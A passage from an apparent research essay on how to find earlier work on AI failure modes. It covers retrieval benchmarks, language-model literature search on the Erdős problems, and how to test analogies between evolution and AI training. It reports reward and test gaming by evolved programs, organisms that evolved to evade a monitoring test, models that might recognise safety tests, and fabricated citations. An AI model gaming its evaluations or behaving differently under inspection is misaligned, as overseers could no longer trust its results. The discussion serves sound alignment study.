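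The BRIGHT benchmark resembles a search for precedents because its questions often share few keywords with the right documents. After further training on BRIGHT, two models found over 95% of the right documents for the questions they had trained on, but only 15% and 25% for new ones. The ideal queries show that the document embeddings allow much better results and that the main difficulty is placing the query near the right paper, although they don't prove that any model could do as well, since they depend on knowing the answers. Rewriting the query is therefore more promising than making embeddings longer.

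Multi-vector models may also help. They keep a separate embedding for each word or part of a word and compare them individually. In a test by Wikum and colleagues, one such model answered 99.8% of new LIMIT questions correctly after training. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of queries and documents, single embeddings must be exponentially large while multi-vector ones can stay manageable. But LIMIT rewards matching individual words, and two fields that studied the same failure may have few words in common.

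### How long the list should be

Ten candidates are too few to give a reranker. Under the hard disguise, extending the list from five places to ten raised the share of right versions that made the list from 10.0% to 55.4% with Gemini and from 2.8% to 21.0% with Qwen. The share was still rising steeply at ten, where the study stopped. The longer list helps partly because near-misses and lighter disguises of the same problem can take up about five places. Alignment papers on the same failure could crowd out precedents in the same way, so a researcher should exclude them from the search.

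Small technical differences also matter near the cut-off. The study ran the same Qwen model on two servers and got almost identical embeddings. Yet among the 500 problems in hard disguise, there were 17 where only one server put the right version in the top ten, and one where only the other server did.

Searching a larger library requires a longer list of results. When S and colleagues added a million unrelated passages to a scientific collection, recall in the first ten results fell by about 20%. Wikum and colleagues found more of the right documents when they extended their lists to 100 results, but still fewer than the ideal queries had found. Kulikowski's trial missed many known matches even with a list of 1,000 pairs.

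These results favour passing hundreds of candidates, perhaps a thousand, to the reranker. A thousand abstracts of 200 words come to 200,000 words, which an inexpensive language model can read in batches. But longer lists produce more false matches. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of unsuitable papers, a list of ten will usually produce none, but a list of 1,000 will produce about 20, and someone has to check each against the original. The reranker that did well in Jung and colleagues' study read 151 candidates, and it might be less accurate on a list several times as long.

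## Searching with language models: the record in mathematics

The searches described so far compare one query with a fixed library. A language-model agent, a model that can use tools such as web search repeatedly, searches in rounds instead. It restates the problem in several ways, searches for each version, and reads the promising papers. If a paper uses a term the agent hasn't tried, the agent can include it in the next query. If a paper proves something close to what the user asked, the agent can also try to supply the missing step.

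Mathematics provides the best evidence of how well searching with language models works, because a mathematician can check whether a published theorem answers a question. It also has many questions whose answers may already be in print. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. The solutions are as scattered as the problems, so "open" often meant only that somebody had searched the internet and found nothing. As a graduate student, Mehtaab Sawhney worked on one of these problems before finding that it had been solved in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that would fit many other papers.

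### Ten solutions already in print

In October 2025 Sawhney thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he gave it to ChatGPT, which located an existing solution. Erdős and a co-author had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, too many to go through by hand.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem that the site listed as open, of which there were 685 at the end of the month. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and results. Each prompt contained a link to a problem or a screenshot of it, with an instruction to look for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. GPT-5 also filtered the responses. The search found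 published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which the model pretended to have found a solution, although it sometimes overrated partial progress.

Problem 515 shows how different vocabulary can hide a solution. It concerns functions *f* of a complex number *z* that, like e^*z*, have a derivative everywhere and are not polynomials. Erdős asked whether there is always a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*(*z*)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper answers a more general question about integrals of e^(−*F*(*z*)), where *F* is a subharmonic function. The value of such a function at the centre of a circle is never greater than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, and setting *F*(*z*) = λ log |*f*(*z*)| gives

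e^(−*F*(*z*)) = |*f*(*z*)|^(−λ)

which is the quantity in Erdős's question. The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and the most distinctive part of the problem is a formula, which is hard to look up with a search engine.

For the theorem to apply, the paper's definition of "subharmonic" must also allow a function to equal minus infinity, as log |*f*| does wherever *f* is zero. GPT-5 pointed out the passages that made the definition clear. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27, so specialists had noticed it before.

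For problem 750, GPT-5 supplied a missing step. The problem concerns graphs, which are networks of points and links. It asks for a graph that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour, yet has many unlinked points in every part of it. More exactly, any *m* of its points must include at least (½ − ε)*m* with no links among them. A 1982 paper had constructed a graph in which any *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m* that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group has at least half of these points, so its size is at least

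(1 − ε)*m* / 2 = (½ − ε/2)*m*

which is more than enough. The step is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have taken it. This was one of the ten cases of partial progress, because it settles the question only for a fixed ε.

The solution to problem 1043 was also hard to find, in this case because it appears only in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke. Erdős and his co-authors had asked whether a certain kind of region in the plane always has a shadow of length 2 or less on some straight line. Pommerenke's remark gives a counterexample whose shortest shadow is longer than 2.386. The paper's review in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, doesn't mention the remark. Most of the work behind the counterexample was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. A search of abstracts would have missed Pommerenke's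 remark, just as it would miss Lenat's paragraph on H59.

### A statistical theorem and the Pareto set

Bubeck and colleagues also describe a connection between fields. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and four co-authors were working on a statistical problem, how to estimate a mixture of several distributions, and had proved a theorem about what they called ratio covers. Let *K* be a set of points with *d* coordinates, none of them negative. A smaller set *A*, chosen from *K*, is an α-ratio cover if for every point θ in *K* there is a point φ in *A* such that

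θ_*j* ≤ α φ_*j* for every coordinate *j*

Their theorem states that if *K* is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points), it has a 32-ratio cover of at most 2^(8*d*) points, however large *K* is.

In August 2025, before the theorem was public, they asked GPT-5 for similar results in geometry and statistics. It answered that an α-ratio cover is essentially an approximate Pareto set, a concept from multi-objective optimisation, which they had not mentioned. Someone choosing an engine design, for example, may want power, economy and durability. The Pareto set consists of the designs that no other design beats in one respect without being worse in another. This set can be very large, so researchers look for an approximate Pareto set, a smaller set that contains, for every possible design, one that is at least as good in every respect up to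 a factor of 1 + ε. If the coordinates are the objectives and α is 1 + ε, this is the definition of an α-ratio cover.

GPT-5 cited a paper from 2000 by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. Zhivotovskiy writes that the paper at first seemed unrelated and that one could have mistaken the suggestion for a hallucination. The connection became clear only when he and his co-authors worked through its proof. If every objective lies between 1/*R* and *R*, the older result gives a list whose size grows like

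(log *R* / ε)^(*d*−1)

The new theorem did not depend on *R*, but it allowed only the crude factor of 32. The older paper prompted Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors to extend their theorem to factors as close to 1 as one likes. For convex sets, the size then grows like

(log(1/ε) / ε)^(*d*−1)

The table compares the two formulas for three objectives and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the sizes grow rather than how long an actual list would be.

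| Range of each objective | Older formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| From a millionth to a million | About 19,000 | About 530 |
| From a trillionth to a trillion | About 76,000 | About 530 |

The 2000 paper meets all three tests for a precedent, because it came first, concerned the same structure and contained something the newcomers could use. They also improved on it, at least for convex sets. But this is only one success, and the people involved chose to report it. Finding a forgotten paper would be a harder test, since the 2000 paper is one of the best known in its field and GPT-5's training data probably included many discussions of it.

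### What a second search found

Two months after the GPT-5 search, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on the 700 problems the site then listed as open. Aletheia's task was to either prove an answer or find one in print. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, and the table shows how many answers remained after each stage.

| Stage | Number |
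|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Of the 13, nine turned out to have published solutions and four appeared to be new. The agent found the published solution to five of the nine. For the other four, it worked out its own solution, and the mathematicians later discovered an earlier one. It missed the existing literature in at least four of the nine cases, even though its answers were correct.

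Most of the nine have low enough numbers that they were probably on the site in October 2025, when the GPT-5 search covered every problem marked open. That search found ten published solutions but apparently missed several others, including the solution to problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, a Cambridge undergraduate announced that GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had done so in a 1977 paper. The student, who had made the same mistake before, called it "quite gut-wrenching" in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

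Feng and colleagues found that the slowest step was establishing whether a solution was already in print and whether it answered the right question, though they had expected checking the proofs to be the hard part. Their count of new solutions fell in stages from nine to four as they searched further, consulted outside experts and made the results public. None of these reductions came from a mathematical error. Problem 1089, for instance, had been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

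Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have easily settled nearly all of them. This is encouraging for someone looking for precedents, because an overlooked paper is also obscure. The amount of checking is less encouraging, since mathematicians had to reject 137 of the 200 graded answers as wrong and another 50 because they answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

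### The Erdős problems in late 2026

AI's early contribution to the Erdős problems was mostly literature search. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October, mainly by finding existing work. By August, according to Quanta Magazine, the Erdős problems site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

Models had also begun to prove things that nobody had known. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, distinguish such results from the many solutions to forgotten problems that needed only small changes to familiar techniques. They chose 68 conjectures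 that were open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per conjecture. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to the benchmark's web page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

A model that can prove many theorems may answer a question without finding out whether someone has already answered it. This is a problem for someone looking for precedents, who wants the earlier paper and whatever it reports about conditions and failed attempts, but not for someone who only wants the theorem.

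### Proofs without their sources

Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had been curious for years about a question in coding theory, the study of how to protect data from errors. In one version, the goal is to choose as few graphs as possible on the same *n* points so that, for every group of two or more points, at least one graph has an odd number of links within the group. Choosing graphs at random shows that about *n* are enough.

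GPT-5 at first answered that nobody could do much better, offering faulty proofs and an invented answer attributed to a question-and-answer site. After the two researchers challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least *n*/2 graphs are necessary, rounding down if *n* is odd. The researchers then showed that this many are enough and believed they had settled the question. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's, but its responses had not mentioned him.

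Later, someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper. This suggests that the form of the request matters, since the first request had asked for an answer rather than for what the model knew. But the later attempt also used a stronger version of the model, and one success doesn't show how reliably this way of asking works.

Feng and colleagues call such reproduction "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for its four rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions. However, a log cannot show what a model learned in training. Proof-checking software cannot detect copying either, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

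AI systems have improved more slowly at citing earlier work than at proving results. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems, had thirty experts grade solutions in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the experts judged that only four of its ten submissions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model with much more computation, solved nine and cited adequately in seven. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied its October release, OpenAI committed to improving the citations in later releases.

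The same thing could happen with failure modes. A model asked why an agent with broad permissions is dangerous might repeat Hardy's argument about the compiler without naming Hardy, and a researcher could then publish it as new. A sensible check is to enter any argument a model produces into a new session and ask who has made it before.

### Long lists of references

The GPT-5 search used a separate query for each problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, show what can happen when a user asks for many things at once. They gave three chat systems the exact titles of computer science papers and asked for the bibliographic details. All the papers were free to read, and an ordinary search for each title listed the right paper first. Wu and colleagues counted a response as a failure if any of its entries was wrong or missing.

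A request for ten papers has more chances to fail than a request for three. To account for this, the third column of the table shows how often ten-paper requests would fail if the chance of an error on each paper stayed the same.

| System | Failures with three papers | Expected failures with ten | Actual failures with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 27% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 48% |

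The strict scoring therefore explains only a small part of the increase. Wu and colleagues found that the systems often retrieved several times as many sources as the user requested, and that these contained conflicting information. GPT-5 tended to refuse or return an incomplete list, whereas Gemini invented details. GPT-5 succeeded with the same papers when the researchers asked for them one at a time.

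In a separate test, the systems were asked to find all the papers on a topic from a given month, and they missed more than 60%. This task is closer to a search for precedents, and the result is the more worrying one because a reader can't tell from a short list of correct papers that others are missing. All three systems are now old, and later ones may do better. Until someone repeats the test, it is safer to ask about one failure mode and one field at a time.

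Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the GPT-5 report, found that even a false reference can be useful. When he asked for the details of one step in a proof, GPT-5 Pro cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to someone who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it named a real paper but gave the wrong authors. As far as he could tell, that paper contained exactly the result he needed.

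### Analogies from memory

A researcher who skips the search and asks a model which other fields have had the same problem is likely to get few and familiar answers. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for ten distinct and diverse analogies to each of a large set of stories and sentences. On average, a model's ten answers came from only about two subject areas, and Grok 4.5 had the highest average, at 3.5. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

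Asking a second model may not help much, since several leading models gave heavily overlapping answers. Telling the models to be more creative produced more variety, but the analogies tended to be worse. These tests used everyday stories and metaphors, so they do not show how narrow the answers would be for a technical failure.

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, found the same narrowness with 50 research problems, mostly in biomedicine. They told three models to look for solutions in other fields and collected 150 answers to each problem. The answers came from only seven or eight fields. They then had the models list the objects in a problem and the relations between them, find another field with the same relations, and then look for a solution there. This produced answers from about three and a half times as many fields.

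In one example, an implant releases a cancer drug into the surrounding tissue. The model matched the implant with a leaking underground tank, the drug with the pollutant, and healthy tissue with the water supply to be protected. This analogy led to software for predicting how pollution spreads through groundwater. Human judges considered this method's solutions more novel than the others in 78% of comparisons, and rated 67% of them a reasonable approach to the problem.

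Listing the relations first is much like writing a domain-stripped description, so this result supports starting with such a description even when an agent does the searching. A third of the solutions still did not seem reasonable to the judges. The model also proposes the second field from memory, so it may miss a field that few people have connected with the problem.

### Problems without an exact statement

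The Erdős searches succeeded partly because each problem has an exact statement. Whether the 1984 theorem covers problem 515, for example, depended on one definition that the mathematicians could look up. Nobody has stated as exactly what it means for an agent to miss the purpose of its reward. Two researchers could read Kerr's article on the insurance company, agree on everything in it, and still disagree about whether it describes the same failure as the boat-racing agent's.

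Even in mathematics, slightly wrong problem statements caused a lot of trouble. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed the point of the question, usually because a term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told the agent which one the site used. For problem 75, Erdős's own wording was at fault. "Reward", "agent" and "safety" have more meanings than most mathematical terms, so an agent given a query about a failure mode could easily find a paper that fits the words but not what the user meant.

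A wrong match in mathematics also tends to be noticed, because the proof fails or a reader of Bloom's site objects. Alignment has no similar list of failure modes on which readers record earlier work, and an agent may not notice its own mistakes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 attempts by AI agents to carry out research tasks in seven scientific fields. It identifies 45 kinds of failure and traces them to a common weakness. The agents, including those using the strongest models tested, did not properly check what they had produced against what they had found.

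Finally, a theorem's assumptions are written down, and it holds wherever they do. Bainbridge's remedies for inattentive plant operators also rest on assumptions about people, machines and training, but she had no reason to state many of them. After an agent finds her article, someone still has to decide which of those assumptions hold for a person supervising an AI system.

The record in mathematics should carry over best to AI failures that researchers have already described mathematically. Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 a definition and a theorem and asked for others like them. An alignment researcher could do the same with the finding that a reward fitted to people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, or with Wang and Huang's model of an evaluation that covers only some kinds of quality. The researcher could then check a proposed match line by line.

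## Telling a precedent from a false analogy, with evolution as the test case

Few proposed precedents come with a theorem that anyone can check. Usually, a researcher has two similar-sounding descriptions and must decide whether a conclusion about one also holds for the other. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed ways to decide this. Evolution is a good test case for these methods because alignment researchers have compared it with AI training in several ways, and some of these comparisons hold up much better than others.

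### When an analogy supports a conclusion

In Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of structure mapping, an analogy depends on relations. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Petersen and colleagues explain that the theory distinguishes this from a mere appearance match, in which the objects are alike but the relations are not. OpenAI's boat-racing agent and Kerr's insurance clerk form an analogy, while the agent and a ferry's autopilot would be closer to a mere appearance match. The theory also gives more weight to relations that connect with one another, so the chain of relations that kept Lenat's H59 in use counts for more than any single link in it.

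However, relations in two domains can match without supporting an inference from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from Peter Achinstein. If swan A has the same colour as swan B, and B has the same colour as C, then A has the same colour as C. "Has the same length as" works the same way among line segments. But the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

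A closer structural match can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars is the more likely place for it, because Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and cold makes life harder. Yet today's frozen Mars is the closer structural match for Antarctica.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse added conditions about causes. She set out an analogy as a table, with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. Known similarities are the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy, terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one, and any new conclusion comes from there. Hesse required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the familiar case, to whatever the argument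 carries over, and that the two cases have no known difference in an essential property. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. For Hesse, that analogy failed when they discovered that the amount of heat, unlike the amount of fluid, can change along the way.

These conditions are sometimes too strict. Mathematicians use analogies although mathematics has no causes, and which properties are essential depends on the conclusion. Paul Bartha (2010) therefore proposed two more flexible conditions. The familiar case must contain a clear connection, which Bartha calls the prior association, between the known similarities and the feature in question. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case.

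For example, among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area? The proof for rectangles is the prior association. Fixing the perimeter fixes the sum of the two sides, the area is their product, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, fixing the surface area fixes the sum of *ab*, *bc* and *ca*, and

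(*abc*)² = (*ab*)(*bc*)(*ca*)

Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the cube does have the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but none of the differences interferes with the proof.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on facts about its own subject. A checklist can at least help a researcher find those facts:

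1. Map the parts. Pair every object and relation that the argument uses.
2. State the causal claim. Say in a sentence what led to what in the familiar case, and why.
3. List the differences, including anything unknown about either case.
4. Ask which difference would break the claim by removing a cause it depends on.
5. Derive a prediction about the new case that could turn out to be false.

Carlier and Davidson took the fourth step when they asked whether Christiano's scenario needed high agency rents. A language model can draft answers for all five steps, but it will miss many of the differences if it sees only abstracts, as Kulikowski's judges did.

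The fifth step can make up for weakness in the second. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as colour and a crooked path. Metal points attracted the fluid, and he wondered whether they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to attraction by metal points, but he could propose a test, and wrote "Let the experiment be made."

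### Programs that evolved to exploit their scores

An evolutionary algorithm copies programs or designs, changes the copies at random and keeps those that do best on a measure called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms surprised them. Many of the surprises came from a flawed fitness function.

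In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some became towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, and some of their scores were nearly ten times as high as before.

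GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Given a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

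The mapping to reward misspecification is straightforward. The fitness function corresponds to the reward function, the experimenter's aim to the designer's, and the evolved program to the trained one. The causal claim is that when a search keeps whatever scores highest, it will tend to find an easy way to raise the score before a harder way that also serves the aim.

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population, while most AI training makes calculated changes to one network. Evolved creatures, unlike some AI models, also usually have no idea that a score exists. Neither difference undermines the claim, which requires only a search, a score and a gap between the score and the purpose. If the claim is right, AI training should exploit such gaps too, and it has done so in many cases, including that of the boat-racing agent.

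The date test needs more care. The collection appeared two years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and most of its stories had previously circulated only by word of mouth, so a search of published papers could not have found them in time. Others were already in print. In 1999 Marc Schoenauer and three co-authors published "Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers". They had tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological measure as the score. The algorithm found layouts that scored very high but that an expert dismissed as impossible piles of rock. The paper predates the alignment work and describes a failure with the same structure. Its title also suggests a use for the failure, finding faults in the measure.

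Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory know the problem as well. Lehman and colleagues quote their first rule, "you get what you select for." Testing for the property they want is often slow, so they select for something easier to measure, and the result can differ from what they wanted in surprising ways.

One of the stories also has a result that alignment researchers can reuse. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

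Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Now the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so that some of them passed by luck. A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability *p* on each occasion and must get through *n* tests without performing it. The chance that it passes them all and then performs the task on a given later occasion is

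*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is highest when *p* = 1/(*n* + 1). With one test, the most successful organism performs the task half the time, and with nine tests, a tenth of the time. Adding tests makes the behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

By the same logic, discarding AI models that fail a safety test may favour those that misbehave rarely or recognise the test, provided the misbehaviour earns reward. The example also suggests monitoring systems while they are in use, as Ofria did. It resembles a model that behaves better under inspection much more closely than its source would suggest, although the organisms were far too simple to intend deception.

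The collection cannot show how often such failures occur, because its editors asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. They believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common surprise in their field, and suggest a survey to measure it.

### Human goals and genetic fitness

The comparison with natural selection, where nobody writes a fitness function, is more contentious. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what could happen if training produces what they call a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for plans using an objective of its own. That objective may differ from the training measure, because it only has to lead to good scores during training.

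Their simplest example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. All the doors in training are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well in training, and they will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects.

Evolution is their example from outside computing. Roughly speaking, natural selection favours organisms with high genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on genes, including through relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited routines. Humans make plans and pursue goals, but few care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Selection for genetic fitness has therefore produced planners with other goals.

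In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof. They did not expect it to withstand close scrutiny, and they give other arguments for their concerns. Later writers gave it more weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, has described human evolution as "the only case we know about". According to the forum post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, the comparison is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's main argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that alignment methods based on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, will fail.

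Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to the mapping itself. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) argues that the closest human counterpart to AI training is the learning a person does in one lifetime. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) develops the argument in more detail. The table shows the two mappings.

| In AI training | Counterpart in Hubinger and colleagues | Counterpart in Pope |
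|---|---|---|
| Training code | None | Genome |
| Training process | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime |
| Trained network | Brain | Connections between neurons |
| Training measure | Genetic fitness | The brain's reward signals |
| Resulting goals | Human desires | One person's values |

Natural selection changes genes, which set up how a brain learns but contain little of what it will learn. Gradient descent directly changes the network that holds what the system has learned. Under some simplifying assumptions, repeated mutation and selection amount to small gradient steps, so the two processes may be more alike than they look. This similarity does not answer Pope's objection, which is about what each process changes.

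Pope's second objection is that selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness, because it can only favour traits that vary, and no early human had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed a similar difference. Early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses, so a desire to spread it would have needed an inborn model of how heredity works. A language model, by contrast, reads a great deal about what people want.

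The third objection is that in human history the learner changed along with the environment. In the maze, one trained agent moves from red doors to blue ones. Each person today learns from birth in the modern world, and so is a newly trained system, not an ancient human moved to a world with contraception. Two systems that learned in different environments will usually behave more differently than one system placed in both, so anyone reasoning from human history will overestimate how badly a single trained model generalises.

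Pope accepts that training can fail to give a system the intended goals. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved, so they are misaligned with their own reward signals, much as Hubinger and colleagues would predict. But people's values are still strongly related to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them, even after becoming very powerful. In 2022 Pope gave about 60% of the weight of evidence to human learning, 4% to human evolution and the rest to other sources, but later shifted much of that weight to results from machine learning.

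### The sudden jump in human abilities

A related argument, known as the sharp left turn, is that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, so an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever its training had done to keep it safe.

Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Most of this learning is lost when a person dies, but people became able to teach some of it to the next generation. If one ten-thousandth survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope argues that AI developers can't make a similar gain by saving learning that is now lost, because they already use most of their computing power to train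 one large model. Fast progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data, but researchers should study those processes directly.

Pope goes further and says that once we understand the human mechanism and see that it does not apply to AI, evolution should play no part in forecasts, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from a comparable case and that nobody applies it elsewhere. Pope answered in the discussion of that response that changing the mapping does not help either. Even if AI developers take the place of natural selection, for example, their reasons for choosing a training method have nothing in common with the causes at work in evolution.

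How closely an analogy must match depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A forecast of how fast or how badly things will go requires the same mechanism in both cases, and Pope's objection is strong against such forecasts. Showing that something is possible requires less similarity. The table separates the claims that people have based on evolution.

| Claim about AI | Difference that matters most | Support from human evolution |
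|---|---|---|
| A trained system can have goals that differ from its training measure | Selection acts on genes, but human learning is a closer example of the same thing | Some, as an illustration |
| The goals will usually be very different | Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, and each generation learns afresh | Very little |
| Abilities will suddenly outgrow alignment | Culture released learning that had previously been lost | Very little, unless AI has a similar bottleneck |

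### Choosing what to count

Even people who accept the comparison with natural selection disagree about what it shows. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the outcome by the success of the species. If intelligence usually made a species stop reproducing, we should find traces of intelligent animals that died out, such as the ruins of cities built by ancient relatives of elephants. Instead, human intelligence led to a very large population. *Biomimetic alignment* likewise asks whether evolution has already solved a similar alignment problem, between animals' genes and their brains.

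*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, considers the future instead. The pessimist expects that people who could move their minds to a better format would have no reason to keep DNA. The optimist replies that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The population figures fit the claim that human desires have served genetic fitness so far, while the prediction about DNA concerns a future in which those desires might no longer do so. Neither the figures nor the prediction settles how an AI system would behave, because the two sides disagree about which outcome counts as success.

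*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes breeding as a closer match than natural selection for training a model to do a particular task. A breeder decides which animals reproduce, as a developer decides what to reward, whereas natural selection has no aim. Digital evolution also resembles breeding, because a fitness function determines what reproduces. The relevant chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is called "You Don't Get What You Train For", which is nearly the opposite of the protein breeders' rule. The breeders' rule is better supported, but it still leaves plenty to worry about, because breeders often select for something other than what they want.

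An experiment could avoid Pope's third objection by training one system, then changing its surroundings while leaving the system unchanged. One story in Lehman and colleagues comes close. Researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the best networks ignored the objects almost entirely. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last response. As with the red doors, the intended behaviour and the simpler one earned the same training score. Putting the objects in random order removed the shortcut. The networks were probably too simple to have goals, so this supports the claim about behaviour better than the claim about goals.

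Language models provide more direct evidence. One condition on Dung and Mai's list is that training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can cause general misbehaviour. This change occurs in a single trained system, so it is evidence about how training generalises that doesn't rely on an analogy with evolution. It does not show that the model has acquired a goal of its own.

The two sides also make different predictions about goals. If Pope is right, the mismatch should shrink when the training material makes the intended goal easy to learn and the developer rewards it consistently. If the stronger reading of evolution is right, large mismatches should remain even then. Researchers could test this by varying how clearly the training data describes a goal, then putting the finished model in unfamiliar situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different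 actions.

### Genes that help the group

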